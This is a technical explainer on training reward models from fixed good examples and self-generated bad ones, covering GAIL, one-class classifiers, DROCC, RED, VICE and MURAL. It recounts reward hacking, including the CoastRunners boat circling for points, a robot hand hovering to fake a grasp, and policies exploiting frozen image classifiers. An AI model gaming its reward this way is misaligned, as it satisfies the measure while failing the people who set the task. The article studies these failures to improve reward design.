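# Learning a reward model from fixed good examples and optimizer-generated bad ones

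## How a reward model learns from fixed good examples and generated bad ones

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the machine so that it repeats high-reward actions more often. The rule that turns a situation into an action is called the policy. The word also refers to the whole system being trained, whether it moves a robot arm, draws pictures or writes text. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns reward as it brings a mug closer to the sink and loses reward if it breaks the mug.

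The policy ends up good only if the reward measures the right thing. Dharna and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Researchers used the game's own points as the reward, assuming that a high-scoring boat would finish the race. The trained boat instead circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20 percent more than human players on average. This is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) first formally defined the idea in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, on average. This standard is so strict that, over the set of all policies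 that involve chance, two reward functions can meet it only if one of them is constant.

For many tasks, nobody can write the reward as a formula. Engineers instead train a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs, and train the policy to raise that score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual recipe for language models in three steps: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. A reward model that isn't updated during the last step is called frozen. Its weakness is that it stays fixed while the policy changes. Early on, high scores correspond to real quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong optimization then pushes the policy toward outputs that were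 rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

One remedy is to keep collecting human feedback as the policy changes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players while contractors compared one- to two-second clips of the latest behavior. The reward model was co-trained, meaning that it kept learning from the policy's new outputs, and they found that the fresh feedback stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People also make mistakes that a policy can exploit. In the same project, as Dharna and colleagues recount, a robot hand hovered between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object, and the team had to add visual cues for depth.

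### The training loop

It is also possible to keep a reward model up to date without asking anyone anything. The scheme needs one collection of good examples, the positives, which somebody gathers before training starts and never extends: recordings of a skilled driver, say, or answers by experts. The policy supplies the bad examples. The loop runs like this:

1. Run the current policy and collect its outputs.
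2. Label all of them bad, whatever they look like.
3. Retrain a classifier to tell these outputs from the positives.
4. Update the policy so that it produces more of what the retrained classifier scores highly.
5. Go back to the start with the new policy.

The classifier is the reward model here, and researchers call it a discriminator because it learns to tell two sources apart. Nobody has inspected the bad examples, called generated negatives, and their label records only where they came from.

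The scheme is appealing because its negatives come from the current policy. Suppose the policy finds a trick that earns a high score, like the boat's trick in the lagoon. The trick then fills the next batch of negatives, the classifier retrains on them, and the trick's score falls. A frozen reward model would keep scoring the trick highly. But an example's label depends only on where it came from, so retraining lowers the score of a newly learned skill just as readily as that of a trick.

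Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is the standard early example, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, trace many later methods back to it. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) trained a policy from a fixed set of expert recordings, without querying the expert further or using a reward from the task. The discriminator classifies state-action pairs, each consisting of the situation at one moment and what the expert or the policy did in it. In every round, they run the policy to collect new pairs, take a gradient step on the discriminator, and then update the policy with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much the policy can change in one update.

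In the original paper, a high discriminator value means "this came from the policy," and the policy is trained to lower it. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, points out that most modern code reverses the labels, so that 1 stands for the expert. The policy's reward is then −ln(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's score, and it grows as D approaches 1. Santana illustrates one round of training with invented scores. The expert's behavior starts at 0.9 and the policy's at 0.3. The policy improves until its behavior scores 0.7, but after the discriminator retrains, the same behavior scores 0.5.

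GAIL worked well in its first tests, which Ho and Ermon ran on nine simulated control tasks. They trained the experts on the true reward so that they could score the imitators on it too. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, GAIL scored 4,516 with four recordings of about 50 state-action pairs each, compared with the expert's 4,463. Behavioral cloning, which trains the policy to copy the expert's action in each recorded situation, scored −494 with the same data. On Humanoid, the hardest task, GAIL scored 10,201 with 80 recordings, compared with 9,575 for the expert and 1,397 for cloning.

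The exception was Reacher, an arm that has to touch a target. With four recordings, GAIL averaged −67, worse than a random policy's −43, while cloning averaged −11. With eleven recordings, GAIL improved to −6. In these experiments, the expert and the policy acted in the same simulator, and the discriminator received short lists of numbers rather than images, with 17 numbers for the state of HalfCheetah and 376 for that of Humanoid. Differences in camera or lighting therefore could not reveal which source the data came from.

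### What the score measures

The drop from 0.7 to 0.5 in Santana's illustration follows from the loss function, and a short calculation shows why. Write p(x) for how common an output x is among the positives and q(x) for how common it is among the negatives. The discriminator assigns each output a score D(x) between 0 and 1. The logistic loss, also called cross-entropy, charges −ln D(x) for every positive and −ln(1 − D(x)) for every negative. A positive with a score of 0.9 costs 0.11, and one with a score of 0.1 costs 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on generative adversarial networks writes the total with equal weight on the two classes:

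loss = −½ · (average of ln D(x) over positives) − ½ · (average of ln(1 − D(x)) over negatives)

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, the paper on image generation from which GAIL takes its adversarial part, worked out the best possible discriminator for this loss. Assume that D can take any value at each x independently of its value elsewhere. Then each x poses a separate problem, which is to make p(x) ln D(x) + q(x) ln(1 − D(x)) as large as possible. The derivative with respect to D(x) is p(x)/D(x) − q(x)/(1 − D(x)). It is zero when p(x)(1 − D(x)) = q(x)D(x), and solving for D(x) gives

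D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The second derivative is negative, so this is a maximum. Dividing top and bottom by q(x) gives r/(1 + r), where r = p(x)/q(x). This density ratio is how common the output is among the positives divided by how common it is among the negatives. Unequal class weights multiply r by a constant. GAIL's reward, −ln(1 − D), becomes ln(1 + r). Neither formula has a term for quality, so the score measures how much an output resembles the good set relative to the policy's current outputs, and it measures quality only to the extent that quality matches this relative resemblance.

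Suppose a policy solves geometry problems and 40% of the positives are correct solutions by algebra. Early in training, the policy uses algebra in 10% of its outputs. An algebraic solution then scores 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, well above the rest, so the policy shifts toward algebra. Once it uses algebra in 40% of its outputs, an identical solution scores only 0.4/(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.5. If the policy overshoots to 80%, the score falls to 0.33, and training pushes that share back down.

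Suppose an elegant, correct solution by reflection also exists but does not appear among the positives. Its p is zero, so it scores 0 whenever the policy produces it. A page of nonsense also scores 0, so the ideal discriminator cannot tell the two apart.

For imitation, the falling score is desirable. When the policy's outputs match the positives exactly, p equals q everywhere, every score is 0.5, and the scores no longer show the policy how to improve. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that this is the only solution of the game between the two networks, given unlimited capacity. However, the falling score means that scores from different rounds are not comparable. An output that scores 0.5 late in training may be better than one that scores 0.8 near the beginning, and a discriminator saved at the end of a fully successful run would give the same score to everything the policy produces.

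Real discriminators don't follow the formula exactly, which is partly an advantage. A neural network cannot set its value at each point separately, so it will usually give some credit to an unseen solution that resembles the positives. Ho and Ermon relied on a similar effect. They note that most situations an expert could meet never appear in a finite set of recordings, so a policy that matched the recorded frequencies exactly would avoid those situations only because data is missing. The formula also leaves D undefined for outputs that occur in neither set. The policy's next update may well produce such outputs, and their scores will depend on how the network extrapolates.

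### Scores that only compare

Language-model systems often use a different loss. The pairwise loss takes two outputs for the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the score of the preferred output to exceed that of the other. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the probability that output A beats output B depends only on the difference between their scores s:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

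The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual winner. If the two scores are equal, that probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the winner's score is higher by 2, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model this way, and they compare its scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. With fixed positives, no person needs to compare outputs, because the positive counts as the winner and the policy's own output as the loser. The best possible score again depends on the density ratio.

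Adding 100 to every score changes none of these probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the method as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. So a pairwise reward model can rank two answers to a question, but you can't tell from its scores whether either answer is good.

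The policy update can be comparative too. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls it the workhorse for improving such reasoning. The procedure samples a group of outputs for one prompt (64 in the original experiments), scores each with the reward model, and computes for each output

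advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / (the group's standard deviation).

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. Older methods also train a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. Here, the group's mean replaces that network.

With group normalization, a uniform drop in scores does no harm. Four answers with scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 have advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If retraining the discriminator lowers every score by 0.1, the advantages stay the same. But scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 also give those advantages. So when the discriminator can barely distinguish the policy's answers from the positives, the small remaining differences, which may be noise, affect the policy as strongly as the large ones did at the start.

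### What decides whether it works

The loop labels all of the policy's outputs bad. At the beginning this is nearly always correct, because an untrained policy acts more or less at random. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, point out that as training succeeds, some of the policy's attempts complete the task but are still labeled bad. Because the discriminator still has to separate these mislabeled negatives from the good examples, it may rely on features that have nothing to do with the task.

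Four recordings were enough good examples for HalfCheetah but not for Reacher, so the number alone does not determine whether a set is sufficient. The set must contain the kinds of good output that the policy might produce. A handful may be enough for a task with one right way of moving. When a task has many good answers, any fixed set will omit some, and the loop has no step that adds them.

The number of generated bad examples grows every round. In the Humanoid experiment, Ho and Ermon collected 50,000 state-action pairs a round for 1,500 rounds, or 75 million negatives, against roughly 4,000 positives in their smallest dataset. GAIL as they wrote it uses only the latest batch and averages each class separately, so the total has no direct effect on the balance. Other systems keep a replay pool, a store of earlier policy outputs that they reuse as negatives. With a pool, q becomes an average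 over the policies that filled it. If half the pool dates from when the policy used algebra 10% of the time and half from when it used algebra 40% of the time, the average is 25%, and an algebraic solution scores 0.62 where the current policy alone would give 0.5. *DeepSeekMath* describes a milder form of replay for its reward model, which trains on new policy samples mixed with 10% historical data.

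Imitation has a natural stopping point, since an imitator, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis remark, is not generally supposed to outperform its expert. A policy better than the positives would have to produce outputs that the positives do not contain, and the ideal discriminator scores those at zero. Continued retraining may not remove the remaining errors either. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often stabilize their blind spots instead of fixing them. Their hypothesis is about reward models in general, and it conflicts with the main attraction of the loop, which is that each new trick becomes a negative in the next round.

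## Judging from good examples alone: one-class classifiers

The training loop labels every policy output bad, and some of those labels are wrong. One-class classification avoids this problem by training a model to recognize a class from its members alone, without negatives. Engineers use it when bad cases are too rare or too varied to collect, as with odd vibrations in a jet engine or intrusions into a computer network. A one-class reward model would train only on the good examples and reward outputs that it classifies as belonging with them.

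An ordinary classifier cannot learn from good examples alone, because a model that labels everything "good" makes no training errors. One-class methods must therefore also keep the region of inputs they accept small.

### Drawing a tight boundary

The one-class support vector machine (SVM) gets that pressure from geometry. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, set out to find a simple region that a new example from the same source would miss with at most a chosen probability, ν. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, write the objective like this:

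minimize ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) · (sum of the ξᵢ)

subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for each of the n examples xᵢ

Here φ turns an example into a list of features, and w and ρ define a flat boundary in feature space. An example counts as normal if w·φ(x) is at least ρ, and ξᵢ is the amount by which example i falls short. The first two terms push the boundary away from the origin, which is used in place of the missing negatives. With the commonly used Gaussian kernel, every example lies on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, so pushing the boundary outward cuts off a smaller cap of the sphere around the good examples.

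Support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin published in 2004, uses a ball with center c and radius R instead of a flat boundary:

minimize R² + (1/(νn)) · (sum of the ξᵢ)

subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

With a Gaussian kernel the two methods are equivalent. By setting ν, the user decides in advance how many good examples to give up for a tighter boundary. Shrinking R² by a small δ lowers the first term by δ, but each example already outside the ball raises the second by δ/(νn). Shrinking therefore lowers the objective as long as fewer than νn examples are outside. With 1,000 examples and ν = 0.05, the ball shrinks until about 50 of them lie on or beyond its surface.

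Both methods need features that suit the data, and for images those are hard to design by hand. Ruff and colleagues' Deep SVDD replaces φ with a neural network and trains it to map the good examples close to a point c. Its simpler version minimizes

(average of ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² over the good examples) + a penalty on large network weights

and scores a new example by its distance from c. This objective has a useless solution. A network that ignores its input and always outputs c puts every good example at distance zero, and every bad one too. Nothing in the loss penalizes this, because no negative has to land far away. Ruff and colleagues call it hypersphere collapse. They prove that it can happen if training is free to move c, or if any layer has a bias term (a constant added whatever the input is). Activation functions with an upper or lower limit other than zero can imitate a bias term and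 cause the same trouble. They therefore fix c at the network's average output on training data just before Deep SVDD training begins, remove all bias terms and use unbounded activations.

Each test of Deep SVDD on standard image collections treated one class as good and the other nine as abnormal. The measure is AUC, the probability that a random good image scores as more normal than a random abnormal one, so guessing gives 50%. On handwritten digits, Deep SVDD scored between 88.5% and 99.7%, depending on the digit. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, it ranged from 50.8% for birds to 75.9% for ships, even with 5,000 good examples per class. A much older method that estimates density directly from the pixels did better on deer, frogs and trucks.

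### The reference behind "abnormal"

Keeping a region small requires a way to measure its size. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) measures it with an explicitly chosen reference distribution. The paper defines h(x) as the density ratio of x, with samples from the reference distribution as the negatives. An example x is abnormal if h(x) is at or below a threshold t.

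This turns the problem into ordinary classification. Draw samples from the reference and label them bad. Give the good examples a total weight of s = 1/(1 + t) and the reference samples the remaining 1 − s. The ideal classifier then assigns x a probability of being good equal to

s·h(x) / (s·h(x) + 1 − s).

This is above one half exactly when s·h(x) > 1 − s, which means h(x) > (1 − s)/s = t, so the classifier's decision boundary is at the chosen threshold t.

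With t = 1 the formula becomes h/(1 + h), which is the ideal discriminator's score. A GAIL discriminator is therefore a one-class classifier whose reference is the current policy, so what counts as abnormal changes every round. In the geometry example, an algebraic solution was normal when the policy used algebra in 10% of its outputs and abnormal when the policy overshot to 80%, although the positives never changed.

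Methods that seem to use no negatives often still rely on a reference distribution. Steinwart and colleagues point out that many popular density estimates implicitly compare the data with a uniform distribution, in which every possible input is equally likely. They defend the common practice of training against artificial negatives, but only if the samples come from the chosen reference distribution and the classifier weights them to match. They warn that other ways of sampling may give bad results.

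They also describe a case similar to reward modeling, where true labels exist but the engineer cannot see them. The reference and the threshold are then guesses about the bad class. A classifier can separate the data from the reference almost perfectly and still separate the two real classes poorly. More data will not fix this, because the error comes from the guesses.

### Searching for negatives near the good examples

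A uniform reference is a weak guess for images. Nearly all of its samples look like television static, and a classifier can reject static without learning anything about birds. Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *DROCC* (Deep Robust One-Class Classification), instead look for negatives close to the good examples. They assume that good examples lie on a low-dimensional surface within the space of all inputs, and that the training set covers this surface well. It follows that most points more than a small distance r from the training examples are bad. The objective, leaving out a penalty on large weights, adds up two costs for each good example x:

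(cost of calling x bad) + m · (largest cost of calling a nearby point good)

The nearby points are those between r and γr away from x, where γ is usually 2 and m is a weight. After some initial training on good examples alone, each update goes as follows:

1. Add random noise to a good example.
2. Move the resulting point in the direction that most raises the classifier's belief that it is good.
3. If the point is now closer than r, push it out to r. If it is farther than γr, pull it back to γr.
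4. Repeat the last two steps several times.
5. Train the classifier to call the original example good and the point bad.

This is a small version of the reward-model loop, except that a gradient search replaces the policy, and examples are labeled bad because they are far from the good ones rather than because of where they came from. It also keeps the classifier from collapsing to a constant output, since labeling everything good would get every negative wrong.

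The labels can still be wrong. In the original definition, a negative has to be at least r away from every training example. Checking this takes a lot of computation, so the working version checks only the distance from the example where the search began, and a negative could land on another good example. Goyal and colleagues report that this did not happen in practice. As a precaution, they allow a lower weight on the negatives, though they left it at 1 for four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

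DROCC beat Deep SVDD on all ten classes. Goyal and colleagues also tried a version that picks its negatives at random from the permitted distances instead of searching for them. The averages in the table cover all ten classes.

| CIFAR-10 class (AUC, %) | Deep SVDD | DROCC, random negatives | DROCC, searched negatives | Nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 61.7 | 79.7 | 81.7 | 69.0 |
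| Bird | 50.8 | 62.8 | 66.7 | 68.3 |
| Deer | 60.9 | 56.1 | 73.6 | 76.7 |
| Ship | 75.9 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 69.1 |
| Average | 64.8 | 69.3 | 74.2 | 59.5 |

On average, about half of the improvement came without any search. The search mattered a great deal for deer and not at all for ships. For birds and deer, measuring the distance to the nearest training image worked better than either neural network.

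DROCC's performance depends heavily on r. If r is too large, the boundary is loose and lets bad examples in. If it is too small, the boundary is so close to the training examples that the network overfits and becomes hard to train. Goyal and colleagues suggest a value near half the square root of the number of input dimensions, about 28 for CIFAR-10, but the values they settled on ranged from 8 for airplanes to 40 for birds. Choosing r is hard without some real bad examples. *Universal Anomaly Detection at the LHC*, a 2024 paper on particle collisions, trained DROCC only on background events but used real signal events to choose its settings and stabilize the results.

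The distance measure can also be wrong. Goyal and colleagues placed 1,024 points on a wave in two dimensions and added eight dimensions of noise. Because of the noise, they had to use a large radius, and DROCC learned a poor boundary. They fixed the problem with a variant, DROCC–LF, which uses some labeled negatives to learn which dimensions to ignore.

But a few real negatives are not enough for an ordinary classifier. Goyal and colleagues trained one to accept handwritten 0s and reject handwritten 1s, then tested it with extra negatives, which were 0s with half their pixels blanked out. With the threshold set to wrongly accept 3% of negatives, the classifier recognized only 54% of real 0s, while DROCC–LF recognized 99.4%. The classifier had seen too little of the bad class, and as *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) notes, abnormal examples need not resemble one another.

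The assumption about distance looks doubtful for written answers, because changing one digit can make a correct calculation wrong, and an answer can stay correct even if every sentence is rewritten. If the positive examples omit one way of solving a problem, answers that use it count as bad under DROCC's assumption.

### A reward that never sees the policy

Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, used a one-class score as a reward for imitation. Their method, RED, starts with a neural network that has random weights and never changes. A second network learns to predict the first one's outputs, but only on the expert's state-action pairs. Its error L is small on pairs like the expert's and usually larger elsewhere. The reward is

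exp(−σL),

with σ set so that most expert pairs score close to 1. The reward is frozen before the policy starts to learn, and policy outputs never serve as negatives. Collapse is possible here too, because a second network that copied the first one perfectly would give every action a reward of 1. In their experiments, ordinary gradient training did not produce this.

With four expert recordings per task, RED did about as well as GAIL on the simulated robot Hopper (3,626 against 3,614), better on Reacher (−10 against −32) and Ant (3,553 against 3,187), and worse on HalfCheetah (3,072 against 4,516). On Walker2d, GAIL averaged 4,878 and RED 4,481, but GAIL's results had a standard deviation of 2,848, compared with 21 for RED.

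The gap was widest in a driving simulator with one human demonstration. Every policy began as a behavioral clone of the driver. Cloning alone produced an average distance of 1,033 before a collision, out of a possible 7,485. Training with RED raised this average to 4,825, while training with GAIL lowered it to 795. During training, GAIL's policy often learned to avoid an obstacle, then lost that ability after the discriminator changed the reward. Part of RED's lead may come from an extra penalty in its reward on this task for ending a run in a situation unlike the expert's.

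A fixed reward also has drawbacks. On HalfCheetah and Ant, RED had to start from a policy already trained by cloning, while GAIL could start from a random one. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues suspect that GAIL's changing reward encourages exploration. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) reports that RED performs worse when expert data are sparse. A later version, in *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025), also models the policy's own behavior to help early exploration, so it again compares the expert with the policy. Because the RED reward is never updated, a policy that finds a bad action with a small prediction error can keep collecting reward for it, much as robots have exploited frozen classifiers of goal images.

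### What correct examples cannot rule out

Each of these methods relies on an added assumption about size, a reference or distance. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked what a detector can learn from correct examples without such an assumption. A hallucination is a fluent but false statement by a language model.

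The problem is framed as a game between an adversary and a detector. The game has a list of candidate worlds, possibly infinite, each defined as the set of statements that would be true in it. The adversary secretly picks one as the real world and also picks the set of statements that the language model can produce. It then shows the detector the true statements one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, so that each eventually appears. The detector can check whether a given statement belongs to a given candidate world and whether the model can produce it. After every example, it guesses whether the model ever hallucinates. It wins if its guesses are correct from some point on, even if it can never identify that point.

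Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can always win this game if and only if a learner could identify the real world from the same examples. If a learner can identify the real world, a detector can check the model's statements against it one by one. To prove the converse, they run the detector on each candidate world as if that world were the model's output. The examples eventually rule out every candidate that leaves out a true statement, and the detector rules out those that include a false one.

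Identifying the world is usually impossible, for a reason that goes back to E. Mark Gold's 1967 work on language learning. If a learner's guess is too narrow, a true statement outside it will eventually show the error, but no example can show that a guess is too broad, because every example fits it.

An example with whole numbers illustrates the argument. Let the candidates for the real world be "1 only," "1 and 2," "1 to 3" and so on, together with "all whole numbers," and suppose the model can produce any whole number. The adversary shows 1 repeatedly. The real world might be "1 only," so the detector must eventually report that the model hallucinates. The adversary then shows 2 repeatedly until the detector reports this again, and moves on to 3. If this continues forever, the adversary shows every whole number, so the real world is "all whole numbers" and the model never hallucinates,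 even though the detector has reported infinitely often that it does.

The impossibility result does not apply to every list of candidates. Karbasi and colleagues give the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on as an impossible case, but this is a mistake, because the greatest common divisor of the examples soon gives the right answer. The mistake does not affect the theorem. The theorem is also consistent with DROCC's results on photographs, because an assumption about distance removes many of the candidates that would make the problem impossible.

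Karbasi and colleagues prove that with labeled negatives, detection is always possible for any list of candidates. In this second version of the game, the adversary lists every possible statement, true and false, with a correct label on each. The detector only has to answer that the model hallucinates once the list contains a false statement that the model can produce. Any such statement appears after finitely many steps, and if none exists, the detector never gives a false alarm. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, found a similar contrast for generating text. For most collections of candidate languages, a large class of models cannot learn from correct examples alone to produce all the valid statements and no invalid ones. With negative examples, this becomes possible for every collection that can be written as a list.

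Karbasi and colleagues take their result as support for human feedback. It does support feedback in which experts mark false statements as false, but it doesn't extend to negatives labeled false because of where they came from. The proof assumes that every label is correct, and a single true statement marked false is enough to make the detector reject a faultless model forever. If the labels came from the training loop, every statement the policy produced would be labeled false, and the detector would return the same result for every policy, good or bad. Even with perfect labels, the theorem holds only in the limit. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many examples the detector needs and whether it still works when some of the negatives are mislabeled.

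## Robots rewarded by a classifier of goal images

A robot's joint sensors cannot detect whether a cloth lies smoothly over a box. A camera image can show this, but it is hard to write a program that recognizes it from pixels. Photographing a finished task is easy, so engineers train classifiers on such photographs and use the classifiers' output as the reward. The positive examples are pictures of outcomes rather than the full recordings that GAIL needs, so nobody has to demonstrate the task.

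The classifier also needs negatives. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, took them from the policy itself. Their method, VICE, runs the same training loop as GAIL, but its positives are success states supplied by the user, often camera images. It also builds the policy's own action probabilities into the discriminator:

D(s, a) = f(s, a) / (f(s, a) + π(a|s))

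Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, which the algorithm can compute, and f is learned. The reward is ln D − ln(1 − D), which simplifies to ln f − ln π. The first term is the learned reward, and the second rewards the policy for varying its actions. Setting D to its ideal value p/(p + q) gives f = p(s, a)/q(s), where q(s) is how often the policy visits the state. The formula therefore corrects for how often the policy takes each action in a state but not for how often it visits the state, so a goal state's score still falls as the policy gets better at reaching it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this biases their negatives.

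They compared VICE with a classifier trained once, on the same success states and an equal number of states from a random policy. They also trained a policy on the true success signal, which is 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. All three tasks were simulated. In Maze, a point moves through a small maze, and the policy's input is a view from above. In Ant, a four-legged robot crawls to a spot 3 meters away, and in Pusher, a robot arm pushes a cylinder to a target. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five trials.

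| Task | Success states | Frozen classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

These figures come from a version of VICE whose objective is success at every time step. A version whose objective is success at least once gave similar results, except that the ant trained on the frozen classifier ended 3.93 from its goal, farther than where it started. VICE did better than the true signal on Ant and Pusher. The true signal gives no reward until the robot happens to reach the goal, while a discriminator can reward partial progress. However, there were only five trials, and the ant's results with the true signal varied widely.

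### Why refreshed negatives help

The frozen classifier learned only from success states and random movement, so its scores are unreliable for the other states that an improving policy reaches. *SERL* (2024), a paper on software for training real robots, calls the states that fool such a classifier "adversarial." A frozen classifier is safe only if its negative examples cover every state the policy could reach, which is rarely practical.

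Suppose a robot has to push a mug onto a coaster. In every success photograph, the arm is next to the coaster. An arm moving at random is mostly elsewhere, so a classifier can tell the success photographs from images of random movement using only the arm's position. A policy trained on the classifier's score would learn to hold the arm beside an empty coaster.

VICE adds pictures of the arm beside the empty coaster to the next batch of negatives. The arm's position no longer separates the two classes, so the classifier has to use another difference, most obviously the mug. Real successes also become negatives once the policy achieves them, but unlike the trick, they resemble the positives. With enough examples, the ideal score of the trick falls to zero, while that of a success falls only to p/(p + q).

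### When the classifier separates too well

The same formula also predicts the opposite failure, a reward that gives no credit for progress. A picture of the mug halfway to the coaster is not a success example, so its ideal score is zero, the same as for a picture of the mug at the far end of the table. If a policy has never reached the goal, its closer attempts then score no higher than its other attempts. The partial credit that helped VICE on Ant and Pusher depends on the network not fitting its data perfectly.

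*MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) tested classifier rewards in a simulated maze with the start in one corner and the success examples in the opposite corner. A classifier trained until it stopped improving gave almost no reward anywhere short of the goal. Stopping the training early and penalizing large weights made the reward smoother, but it drew the policy toward places that were close to the goal in a straight line and on the wrong side of a wall.

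*Self-Improving Robots* (2023), which used VICE on real robots, warns that an accurate classifier can make the reward sparse. Its methods for softening the classifier's boundary include randomly cropping and shifting the images, limiting how sharply the network's output can change, and mixup, which trains on pairs of images blended in the same proportion as their labels. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a bonus for unfamiliar states to the VICE reward, so that the robot keeps exploring when the classifier provides no guidance.

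Li and colleagues changed how the classifier computes its probabilities. Their method uses conditional normalized maximum likelihood (CNML), which scores a state s in three steps:

1. Add s to the training data with the label "good," fit the classifier, and record the probability a that it now gives to s being good.
2. Remove that entry, add s with the label "bad," fit the classifier again, and record the probability b that it now gives to s being bad.
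3. Set the reward to a/(a + b).

If the data already contain many states like s labeled bad, one extra "good" label barely changes the fit, so a is small, b is close to 1, and the reward is near zero. If s is unlike anything in the data, the classifier can fit either label, so a and b are both close to 1 and the reward is about 0.5. An ordinary classifier might confidently give that state a reward of zero.

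The calculation is exact when the classifier is a lookup table with a separate entry for each state. Let G be the number of success examples at a state and N the number of visits labeled bad. The best-fitting probability of "good" is the fraction of good labels. Adding a good label makes it a = (G + 1)/(G + N + 1). Adding a bad label instead makes the probability of "bad" b = (N + 1)/(G + N + 1). The denominators cancel in a/(a + b), which leaves

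reward = (G + 1) / (G + N + 2).

A state with no success examples and 98 visits gets a reward of 1/100 = 0.01. A state with one success example and 97 visits gets 2/100 = 0.02. A state the policy has never visited gets 0.5, which is 25 times the reward for the known success. When G = 0, the reward is 1/(N + 2), similar to the bonuses other exploration methods give for rarely visited states.

With the lookup table, then, the policy earns more reward by visiting a new state than by returning to a success state it has reached many times. Li and colleagues reduce this effect by training on equal numbers of good and bad states, which keeps the visits from outweighing the success examples. They also replace the table with a neural network, so unfamiliar states earn more reward if they resemble the success examples.

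Fitting a network twice for every state is slow. On the hardware used to test MURAL, scoring one state this way took 15 to 21 seconds, and a round of training with 1,000 new states would have taken four to six hours. MURAL therefore uses meta-learning to find starting weights from which a single training step comes close to either fit. This cut the time per state to about 0.009 seconds and the time per round to 39 to 74 seconds. A round with an ordinary classifier took 20 to 48 seconds.

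Li and colleagues tested MURAL on seven simulated tasks: two mazes, three robot-arm tasks, a walking robot in a maze and a robotic hand that repositions an object. They provided 150 success examples for each task and ran each method five times. MURAL learned faster than VICE and often reached a higher success rate. It also matched or outperformed a hand-written reward based on straight-line distance to the goal.

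Exploration alone does not explain MURAL's improvement. VICE with an added novelty bonus did not perform as well as MURAL, and neither did a version of MURAL whose CNML classifier saw no success examples. When Li and colleagues shuffled the maze's coordinates so that neighboring places no longer looked similar, MURAL still solved the task in most runs, while VICE did not. But MURAL did better on the original maze, where resemblance to the success examples was informative.

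Another test gave MURAL an incomplete set of positives. The policy started in the middle of a maze and received success examples only from the left side. The environment also gave rewards at other places on the right, closer to the start. VICE went left and got stuck. MURAL kept exploring both sides, found the rewards on the right and then concentrated on them. But it could recognize those places only because the environment rewarded them. A classifier trained on the left-side examples alone would have treated them as unfamiliar, and their score would have fallen with each visit.

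### Asking a person about the highest-scoring states

A person can supply the missing positives. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) introduced VICE-RAQ (for "reinforcement learning with active queries"), which combines VICE with occasional questions to the user. At fixed intervals, the algorithm picks the state with the highest score since the last question and asks whether it is a success. If the user says yes, the state is added to the positives. Otherwise nothing changes, because VICE already treats every visited state as bad.

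Active learning often asks about the examples on which the classifier is least certain, but Singh and colleagues found that this worked poorly here. The highest-scoring states include the false positives that a policy exploits. The others are real successes that the loop has labeled bad, so each "yes" to a query about one also corrects a mislabeled negative.

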